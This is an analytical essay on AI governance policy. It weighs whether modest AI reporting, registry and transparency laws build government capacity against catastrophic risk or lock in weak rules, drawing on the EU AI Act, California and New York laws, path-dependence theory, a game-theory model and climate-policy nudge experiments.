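# Do modest AI reporting laws build the capacity to govern catastrophic risk, or lock in weak rules?

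## The measures in question and the two arguments about them

AI reporting laws require companies that build AI systems to tell a government or the public which models exist, how the companies test them, and what has gone wrong in use. Most of these laws ban nothing and require no licence. The European Union included several reporting duties in its AI Act of 2024. California and New York followed in 2025 with narrower laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

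Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They found that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. This leaves consensus measures, which are policies that groups with quite different aims can all accept. Some of these groups care about discrimination or privacy, others about commercial certainty, national security or catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, which the state laws put at 50 deaths or $1 billion.

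People who worry about catastrophe have the most reason to ask whether modest laws are worth passing. The capacity argument is that such laws build state capacity (staff, expertise, data, procedures and legal authority) that a government can later use against catastrophic risk. The lock-in argument is that modest first laws determine the content of later ones and use up the political will to pass stronger ones.

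### Four kinds of measure

A registry is an official list on which companies must enter their models, algorithms or other details. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose one for frontier models. Before releasing a model, developers would register it and give its size, training data, security measures and test results. They would check the entry twice a year but would not need a licence. The AI Act provides for a different kind of registry, an EU database of high-risk AI systems.

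A reporting duty requires a company to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, for instance, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that in other fields businesses typically must report, while members of the public can choose whether to.

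A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish information. For example, the European Commission's list of duties for general-purpose models includes a public summary of the training data. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that publication lets academics and civil society examine the material but can expose trade secrets, while a confidential report can go into more detail.

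An information-gathering power lets an authority demand documents or answers that a company has not volunteered. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* gives the Commission this power over providers of general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may then evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Until these powers took effect in August 2026, officials depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access.

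Each measure also needs a rule about whom it covers. For frontier models, legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the law. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical steps. Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training ends, and so before anyone can test what the model does. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and at 10²³ for models using mainly genetic sequence data (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ with a test of company revenue. The AI Act starts its basic duties at 10²³ and its heaviest at 10²⁵, and the AI Office can also designate smaller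 models.

A tenfold difference in the compute threshold greatly changes how many models exceed it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Winter and Bullock expect any fixed number to become outdated quickly, because smaller models keep getting more capable. They point to SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. CSIS suspects that the whole development cost much more, which would weaken the example. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update the definition, but they understand why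 legislators hesitate to do that. The fixed cost figure probably went into SB 1047 to reassure small companies, and it made the bill easier to accept even though it would have become outdated.

### What four groups want from one reporting duty

Article 73 of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems. These are safety components of certain products and systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as decisions on loans. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate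 measures. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the Commission's draft guidance gave the duty several purposes, including early warning for authorities and accountability for providers.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

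Ethics advocates care most about reports of rights breaches. An authority that receives one must inform the public bodies responsible for the rights involved. Where another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, Article 73 requires reports only of these breaches, and A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples for financial firms. When the Commission set out to simplify EU technology law, the civil-liberties group Liberties responded with *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), which calls for enforcing Article 73 as it stands. Advocates also care about who counts as a victim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the Commission asks narrowly about users, whereas the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asks in its reporting framework whether an incident affected groups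 such as children or trade unions.

Companies want to know what they must report and to be assured that reporting will not harm them. DLA Piper records broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. Kolt and colleagues write that companies also worry about losing trade secrets, damaging their reputation, facing legal liability, and disclosing while competitors stay silent. A duty that binds every company removes the last worry. On liability, the Commission says in its template for the parallel duty under Article 55 that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Kolt and colleagues add that requiring developers to hand over safety test results may lead some to test less rigorously. They suggest legal safe harbours for companies that report.

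Security agencies need to hear quickly about attacks on infrastructure and about models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, so the two-day deadline suits them. They also have reason to prefer confidential reports to publication, though hostile actors could intercept even confidential reports. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might send the most dangerous findings only to some agencies.

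People concerned with catastrophe want warning before harm occurs, but Article 73 offers little because it requires reports only after a harm. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses and evidence that a model can deceive people, help make weapons or seek power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for judging incident-reporting arrangements. It lists the existence of a legal duty separately from coverage of near misses and precursors of major risks, so a country can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

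All four groups can thus support "incident reporting" while disagreeing about what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* links the differences between existing reporting forms to a lack of consensus about what the reports are for. This matters for the capacity argument because an authority that has spent five years collecting reports of injuries and unfair loan decisions has gained some practice but has no record of dangerous capabilities, and it would need a rule change to start one.

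### The capacity argument

Winter and Bullock make the case at length. They assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can yet say what its risks will be, that some government oversight will prove unavoidable, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should hold back from heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate. Applied to a reporting law, the argument is a chain:

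1. The law passes, because it costs companies little.
2. An agency gains data, staff, working definitions and legal authority.
3. The law and the agency survive changes of government.
4. Legislators or officials extend the law, or turn it, to catastrophic risk in time to matter.

Most of the literature is about what the agency gains. McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry lets officials identify which models a later rule should cover, and that running one teaches them technical skills they lack. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency that starts collecting information only in an emergency will make worse decisions and handle company secrets less safely. But reporting also requires some of the capacity it is supposed to build. Kolt and colleagues say that the body receiving reports needs information security, technical competence, legal authority with resources, and independence, and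 they count a shortage of such capacity among the main obstacles to reporting. Winter and Bullock think that American state governments generally cannot process sensitive reports securely, so they prefer transparency requirements at state level. A law that only makes companies publish information may leave the state with few new staff and little new data of its own.

The last link can take two forms, layering and conversion. Layering adds new rules without replacing old ones. For example, Winter and Bullock want independent audits to follow once reporting duties are in place. Conversion uses an existing rule or institution for a new purpose, as when an agency searches a database of consumer complaints for signs of dangerous capabilities.

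Winter and Bullock also answer the worry that officials with more capacity will use it too eagerly. They reply that gathering information and hiring staff are not weighty powers and do not lend themselves to abuse. That is fair, but an agency with only these powers may learn that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop its release. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to do so. Stopping a release would take another law, and the lock-in argument is about whether legislators will pass one.

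### The lock-in argument

Here too the law passes, but the consequences run differently:

1. The law passes, and its supporters present it as a success.
2. Other legislatures copy its definitions, thresholds and duties, which become a template.
3. Companies invest in complying with the template and defend it against change.
4. Legislators treat the matter as settled.
5. Stronger bills fail, or pass without their stronger clauses.

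The general mechanism is path dependence, in which early choices make later departures harder. After SB 53 reached its final form, bills in New York and Massachusetts moved rapidly towards the same narrow disclosure duties. CSIS says a "lock-in effect" may explain this, but its own account also supports another explanation. The same few companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in successive negotiations, and industry opposed the stricter clauses, so those clauses might have been dropped even without a Californian law to copy.

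The role of companies in the chain is plausible because the safety documents that the state laws require resemble those that leading developers already wrote voluntarily. Keeping this template costs them little, and any departure from it would cost more. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a legislature that acts so rarely may not return to a subject for years. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would make such a delay more serious, because a modest federal law could then block stronger state laws as well.

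Winter and Bullock accept the underlying premise. They write that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", and conclude that governments should not commit early to strict rules. But if they are right, light rules should also be hard to change. Their best reply would be that a reporting duty doesn't commit a government to any particular approach, so it leaves little to undo. This seems right for a law that only specifies what companies must send to an agency, but it is much less convincing for one that also fixes which models are covered or overrides other laws.

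### Four questions for the evidence

Neither chain can be judged as a whole, but each has links that leave traces.

1. **Did the measure survive?** A change of government is the main test. If the measure ended, the capacity argument fails for that case. The lock-in argument may not: the compute threshold of Executive Order 14110 outlived the order and, according to CSIS, remains the reference point for most state bills.
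2. **Did anyone turn it to catastrophic risk?** The evidence would be an agency using the data, staff or powers it gained from the measure to assess such a risk or act on it. Holding the data is not enough.
3. **Did legislators strengthen it?** Lower thresholds, compulsory audits or wider definitions of an incident would count against lock-in. A law that stays unchanged for years is weaker evidence in favour, since its authors may never have wanted more.
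4. **Did it displace something stronger?** This is the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence would be a stronger bill with real support that failed after the modest law passed, with legislators giving the existing law as their reason. The order of events settles some cases. SB 53 cannot have defeated SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year before he signed SB 53.

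Both arguments can be right, because each may hold for different measures. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, since a president can revoke it without a legislative vote. A confidential report to a well-staffed agency builds more capacity than a document on a company's website, and a definition that officials can revise is less likely to constrain later legislators than a number written into a statute.

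Both arguments can hold for the same law. The AI Act lets the AI Office bring additional models under the strictest duties, which is the kind of flexible authority the capacity argument calls for. But the Act also fixes the choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As Winter and Bullock report, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with the full set of duties, and the AI Office cannot change the choice to regulate models.

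## What theory says about whether early laws grow or stay fixed

The AI Act is easy to extend in one respect and very hard to change in another. Political scientists have long studied why some rules grow and others stay fixed, and economists have modelled how companies respond to weak rules. Their theories do not consistently favour the capacity argument or the lock-in argument, but they help identify when a reporting law would lead to stronger rules and when it would obstruct them.

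### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality" because it aims to keep as many regulatory options open as possible. It depends on four premises, some of which they defend much more fully than others.

They ask only what policy readers should support if they accept the first premise, that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years. They do not defend that premise, since others have debated it at length.

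They support the second premise, that nobody can yet say what the risks will be, by pointing to the poor record of past forecasts. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

The third premise, that some government oversight is unavoidable, rests on the military uses of AI. The argument is that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power would not let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If oversight is coming anyway, companies also have an interest in making it competent, because an unprepared government may act late and harshly. But even if oversight is unavoidable, it may not come until after a catastrophe.

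The fourth premise is that the necessary institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design legal authorities that are both flexible and lawful. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Most of the support for this premise concerns hiring. Private companies can pay many times a government salary, and US hiring procedures are slow and outdated. Winter and Bullock consider even the UK's AI Security Institute underfunded, although it has roughly ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The premise is plausible, but they do not say how long any existing agency took to become competent.

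They argue from these premises that almost any spending on capacity is worthwhile, since even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify a 95% chance of wasting the money. This calculation assumes that the worst result of a capacity-building measure is wasted money. But according to the lock-in argument, a modest law can also prevent a stronger one, so the 95% may include outcomes worse than doing nothing.

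Their appeal to people who want stricter rules rests on the same assumption. A treaty against frontier AI development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so they say that supporters of such measures should back modest laws and keep campaigning for more. That is good advice if the modest law does not make the stronger one less likely.

### What stickiness does to each argument

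The fourth premise is a reason to start early, and the claim that regulatory regimes are sticky is a reason to start lightly. But the stickiness that helps a modest law survive a change of government also makes the law harder to extend, and the capacity argument depends on both survival and extension.

Winter and Bullock themselves rely on stickiness when they discuss preemption. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI laws, originally meant to last ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to follow it with substantial AI legislation. By the same reasoning, Congress would probably neither repeal a modest federal reporting law nor return to improve it.

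One proposed answer is to write flexible laws. Besides leaving definitions to an agency, legislators can set companies a goal and let them choose how to reach it. They can also write if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. An if-then rule could be especially useful against catastrophic risk, because the strong duty would already be in the statute and would not need a second vote. But it would lose much of what makes a reporting law acceptable, since a company that does not mind sending an agency a report every few months may well fight a power to halt its releases, even one not yet in effect. The US Supreme Court has also recently restricted how much authority Congress can hand to agencies, which limits the option of leaving definitions to them.

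### Early choices in the California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) argues that early choices about technology and governance shape policymakers' later options. It makes this path dependence one of its eight principles.

Its main case is the internet, whose designers wrote the first protocols for a small number of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet became commercial, many more parties had a stake in the existing design, and the opportunity to secure its foundations had passed.

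The early internet is a clear case of path dependence, but in engineering rather than law. The lasting mistake was a set of insecure protocols, and policymakers made it worse by responding to incidents one at a time. That is a good reason to act early, but it is little evidence on whether a weak early law would have been better or worse than no law. Winter and Bullock also use the early internet, but as a success for hands-off government. The two readings are compatible, since one concerns security and the other innovation, but the case is not a simple precedent for either side.

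Tobacco is more relevant to modest laws. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first regulation required cigarette packets to carry one line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to the California report, companies lobbied for this line in place of a fuller warning. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones, and weaker federal rules preempted stronger state efforts. This history matches the main parts of the lock-in argument, because the first rule was mild, the industry preferred it to the alternatives, and federal law kept the states from going further.

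Even so, the rule did not stay fixed. Congress strengthened the wording in 1969 and again in 1984, although it kept the bar on separate state labels. The largest change came through the courts. In 1998 the four biggest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than permanent lock-in: a weak federal rule with preemption blocked one route to stronger protection for decades, and pressure for change then grew in the courts.

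The California report also describes three fields in which rules developed well. US agencies re-evaluate pesticides after approving them and can change the requirements as the science changes. Building codes became detailed through long trial and error, as officials incorporated new knowledge about earthquakes and fire. The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nearly a decade after Volvo introduced the modern design and despite opposition from car makers. Regulators in the first two fields revise rules as part of their ordinary work. The report similarly recommends that policymakers be able to update the number in an AI threshold, and to replace the metric if it stops being useful.

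### Increasing returns and policy feedback

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains how an early choice can become hard to reverse. He distinguishes two meanings of path dependence. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones and may even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction. In the narrow sense, which he prefers, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because continuing becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives and switching becomes harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

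He illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this until the urn is full. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 80%. Once it holds a thousand balls, another draw hardly changes the proportions. The final mixture could be almost anything, but it depends mostly on the early draws, which were largely luck.

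Pierson draws on the economist Brian Arthur to list several consequences of such a process. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start, change gets harder as the process goes on, and early accidents do not cancel out. The result may also be worse in the long run than an alternative people gave up. He thinks politics is especially prone to these effects, partly because political institutions are designed to resist change and because people in authority can use their power to gain more advantage.

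If reporting laws follow the urn model, the first few statutes matter far more than later ones. Once several states use the same definition of a frontier developer, a legislator who proposes a different one has to explain why companies should comply with both. Compliance staff, auditors and lawyers will also have learned the existing definition. But legislators do not choose at random, and they can look at how a law has worked before they copy it. The model fits best where they copy mainly for uniformity.

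A related idea is policy feedback, in which a law changes the politics around it. The law can give people resources or reasons to defend it, and it can change what they expect from government. Pensions are the standard example, because the people who receive them vote to protect them. A reporting law creates few such beneficiaries, because it gives members of the public nothing they would notice losing.

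A transparency requirement produces documents that journalists, academics and campaign groups can use, and some of them will defend the law or ask for more detail. A confidential reporting duty may teach officials much more, but few people outside the agency see the results. Policy feedback therefore suggests that the measures that build the most capacity may have the fewest defenders. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing summaries of the reports it receives.

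Under the broad meaning of path dependence, a weak law could also lead to a strong one by provoking a reaction. If reports repeatedly show serious incidents that the agency has no power to prevent, legislators may conclude that reporting is not enough and replace the law with a stronger one. The lock-in argument would not lead us to expect this outcome.

### Layering, conversion and drift

Increasing returns explain stability better than they explain change. Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as abrupt ones. Their first example is the British House of Lords, which began in the thirteenth century as informal consultations between the Crown and landowners. By the early nineteenth century it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of British politics, and it later survived changes that might have been expected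 to end it.

Theorists of gradual change distinguish four ways a rule can develop. The most likely one depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block formal changes and how much discretion officials have in applying it.

| Type of change | What happens | Can defenders block formal changes? | Discretion of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside the old one | Yes | Low |
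| Drift | The rule stays the same, but its effect changes with circumstances | Yes | High |
| Conversion | Officials use the rule for a new purpose | No | High |
| Displacement | A new rule replaces the old one | No | Low |

A detailed reporting statute with influential defenders is most likely to grow through layering, in which new rules are added to existing ones. Companies can stop the legislature from replacing the statute, and officials have little room to reinterpret it, so supporters of stronger rules try to add to it. A requirement to audit existing reports for accuracy, for example, is easier to pass than a new licensing system. But the audit requirement also inherits the first law's coverage, so it misses any models that the first law leaves out.

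A rule drifts by default when nobody has the votes to revise it. A fixed compute threshold drifts as smaller models become more capable. If computation gets cheaper, the same threshold can also cover companies that legislators never intended to include. An agency's practice can drift too. Officials may keep receiving reports after the staff who could interpret them have left, and the law would look unchanged from outside.

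If legislators will not act again, the capacity argument depends most on conversion. Conversion requires officials with wide discretion and opponents who cannot stop them from using it. A general power to demand information is easier to convert than a form with ten fixed questions. But companies often accept a reporting law because it limits what officials can ask for, so a measure that everyone supports may have that support because it rules out conversion.

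### How long legislators pay attention

These theories describe what happens to a rule over years, while John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about the shorter periods in which legislators will consider a subject at all. In his account, change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem at the same time as somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. He calls such a period a policy window.

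A policy window can close because the public loses interest or key officials leave. It can also close because legislators have passed a law and feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if the law does little. This last cause is the fourth step of the lock-in argument. It predicts that a reporting law does the most damage when it passes at the height of public concern, when legislators might have agreed to more, and much less when it passes in a quiet period. Researchers have used experiments to test the separate question of whether the public reacts in the same way as legislators.

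Kingdon also argues that success in one area can open a window for policy change in a neighbouring one, because it establishes a principle and leaves behind a coalition that knows how to win. This supports the capacity argument, since after the first reporting law, opponents can no longer say that government has no role in frontier AI.

The California report warns that policy windows do not stay open indefinitely and treats this as a reason to act promptly. That makes sense if the alternative is doing nothing, but if a stronger law is also achievable, a short window is a reason to pursue the stronger law the first time. A serious AI incident could open another window at short notice, and an agency that has read several years of reports should be better placed to have a proposal ready.

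### A model in which a weak rule reduces safety

Both arguments are about later laws, but a weak rule could also do harm directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to model this possibility with a regulator and two companies. One company, the generalist, creates a general-purpose model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical product.

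The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue. The generalist's share is δ.
3. The generalist invests and brings the technology to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist invests further and brings it to the final level, β₁.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that companies invest in, and customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue is r times β₁. The cost of each company's investment rises with its square, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The profits are:

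- generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose r and both cost factors equal 1, and the companies share revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn from the addition. The generalist also invests 0.25, so final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

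Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist can invest nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then earns 0.245 and spends about 0.240, which leaves it a tiny profit and a reason to stay in the market. The generalist earns 0.245 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

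Safety falls further at some lower floors. With an equal split, the formulas imply that every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the level of the floor. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to invest as before and the rule has no effect. The harmful floors are therefore a little below the level of safety the companies would have chosen without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also ran simulations in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the effect under each of the three bargaining rules they tested.

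When the regulator instead sets floors for both companies, at 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, final safety rises to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much from the start, but without a binding rule neither could trust the other to do so. This is one explanation for why companies sometimes ask for regulation, so industry support for a law does not show that the law is too weak.

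The theoretical model is not evidence against reporting duties. In it, the generalist cuts its investment only because the law forces someone else to reach a minimum level of safety. A duty to report incidents sets no such minimum, so the generalist has no guaranteed improvement to rely on. The frontier laws in California and New York also apply to the companies that create general-purpose AI models, while the harmful rule in the theoretical model applies only to those that adapt them.

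The model also assumes that all players know how safe the technology is, whereas reporting laws exist because officials do not. The regulator moves only once, so the game leaves out a later legislature's choice to strengthen the rule or leave it alone. The result is more relevant to laws that set safety standards for AI products in particular sectors but not for the underlying AI models. A reporting duty could reduce safety in a different way if companies tested less to have less to disclose, as Kolt and colleagues fear.

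### The fear of a foothold

Some opponents of AI regulation oppose modest laws because they expect those laws to grow. Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as an advocate of "permissionless innovation", in which people can develop a technology without first asking the state. Government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. From this point of view, a reporting law creates an agency with staff and a budget, and its officials have reasons to look for problems that justify further powers.

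In response to a version of this objection, Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot promise officials will never abuse new authorities, and that reporting duties could become burdensome. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also think that keeping regulators weak could end up hurting industry, since a government that knows little about AI may overreact in a crisis.

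This may reassure someone who worries about abuse, but it will not persuade someone who objects to any growth in regulation, since Winter and Bullock want audits to follow the reports. Supporters of the capacity argument and people who fear a foothold both expect a reporting law to lead to more regulation, but they disagree about whether that would be good. If the lock-in argument is right, both groups are mistaken, and opponents of heavy regulation have less to fear from modest laws than they think.

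Legislators who fear that a modest law will lead to stricter ones also affect what it contains. To win their votes, the law's sponsors can offer guarantees such as a narrow mandate, a threshold fixed in the statute, an expiry date or preemption of state laws. Each guarantee makes the law easier to pass but harder to build on. Some lock-in may therefore come from the bargain that passed the law, before path dependence has had any effect.

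### How likely does survival have to be?

The following illustration puts the two arguments into one calculation. The numbers are invented. Let p₀ be the chance of getting an adequate law on catastrophic risk in time if the modest law never passes. Let p₁ be that chance if the modest law passes and survives, p₂ the chance if it passes and a later government repeals it, and s the probability that it survives. The modest law helps if

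s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂ > p₀

Suppose the chance of getting an adequate law without the modest one, p₀, is 0.20. If the modest law survives, the data and staff it provides raise that chance to 0.30. If a later government repeals it, the chance falls to 0.15, because the staff have left and legislators have already used up their attention on it. The modest law then helps if its chance of survival, s, is greater than (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.15), or one third. At an 80% chance of survival, the overall chance of an adequate law is 0.27. At 20%, it is 0.18, which is lower than the 0.20 chance without the modest law.

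If lock-in reduces p₁ from 0.30 to 0.18, both outcomes are below 0.20, and the law is not worthwhile whatever its chance of survival.

However, repeal does not have to be harmful. Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under it was never finalized, but state legislators still use the order's compute threshold. If a repealed measure leaves behind useful definitions and trained people, p₂ could be higher than p₀. The table shows the results if p₂ is 0.22.

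| Chance if the law survives (p₁) | Chance if the law is repealed (p₂) | When the modest law helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | s above one third |
| 0.18 | 0.15 | Never |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | Always |
| 0.18 | 0.22 | s below one half |

In the last row, the law is useful only if it is fairly likely to disappear, because it is an obstacle while it is in force, but the knowledge gained from it remains afterward.

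The calculation counts only the effect on later legislation. A modest law may also prevent some harm by itself, which would be a reason to pass it even if the inequality narrowly failed. A bigger problem is that s and p₁ are not independent. A law that costs companies little and suits their existing practice is more likely to survive, but companies may resist changing it for the same reasons. Making a law more comfortable for industry can therefore raise s while lowering p₁. Giving an agency the power to revise definitions could raise p₁ without lowering s as much, if companies do not treat that power as a reason to seek repeal.

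## Experiments and surveys on whether modest measures reduce support for stronger ones

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a modest AI law reduces support for a stronger one. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, where researchers have tested whether small, painless measures reduce support for a carbon tax.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such experiments in 2019. Their modest measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. It would automatically enrol households in a renewable energy plan that they could leave. The stronger measure was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

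In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Half decided only whether to introduce the tax. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of the second group chose the tax, compared with 70% of the first.

Later experiments varied how the tax was described, the order of the decisions and the policy area. For retirement savings, the nudge was automatic enrolment in a workplace pension, and the stronger measure was an expansion of social security with higher contributions. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

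| Participants compared | Stronger measure | Nudge | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | Energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | Energy | 72% | 63%* |
| 399 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Energy | 46% | 38%* |
| 402 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Retirement | 44% | 44%* |
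| 409 online | Carbon tax | Energy | 61% | 43% |
| 401 online | Social security | Retirement | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy school alumni | Carbon tax | Energy | 76% | 59% |
| 320 policy school alumni | Social security | Retirement | 64% | 54%* |
| 379 online | Carbon tax | Energy | 70% | 60%* |

When the nudge and the stronger measure addressed the same problem, support for the stronger measure fell by 8 to 19 percentage points. A retirement nudge had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so the drop was not simply due to reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Similarly, an AI law's duty to report unfair loan decisions might reduce support for rules on catastrophic risk only slightly if voters see the two as separate problems, and more if they see both as "regulating AI".

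The effect ran in only one direction. Deciding on the carbon tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which was about 86% in either order. If the same is true of AI, campaigners would not reduce public support for a reporting law by asking for a stronger law first.

Hagmann and his co-authors think a nudge gives people false hope of solving a problem without paying for it. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers therefore told one group that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax in this group was 72%, compared with 60% among people who had considered the nudge without that information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to reduce other taxes similarly raised support, to 73%. Neither message significantly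 changed support for the nudge.

Sponsors of an AI reporting law could use the first remedy by saying that the law does not prevent a catastrophe. The experiment suggests that saying so would not make the law less popular, but politicians usually want credit for the laws they pass and may be reluctant to point out this limit.

### Household energy saving in Japan

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel studied people's own efforts instead of a proposed policy. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan suspended most of its reactors, and a national campaign encouraged people to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. Half ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign. The others received either a description of the campaign without a checklist or no information about it,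 according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

People who completed the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that the loss of support did not depend on political ideology.

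Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had done enough. To test it, he sent checklists to about 200 people who had not received one the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. However, Werfel did not randomly assign how many boxes people ticked, and people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways.

A checklist with a single easy action, such as having recycled something in the past week, had no statistically significant effect, which fits the idea that support falls only when people feel they have made progress. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Agreeing that recycling matters saves no energy, so a sense of progress is unlikely to fully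 explain the effect. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself reduced support, but the results were inconclusive.

The study is less relevant to reporting laws than the experiments on nudges are, because a reporting law requires nothing of ordinary citizens. They have no efforts of their own to recall when someone proposes a stricter law.

### Replications and null results

A New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks (small rural properties) found a similar effect. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture, according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. The reading was more likely to reduce support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy, so here too the effect was stronger when the small action and the larger policy concerned the same problem.

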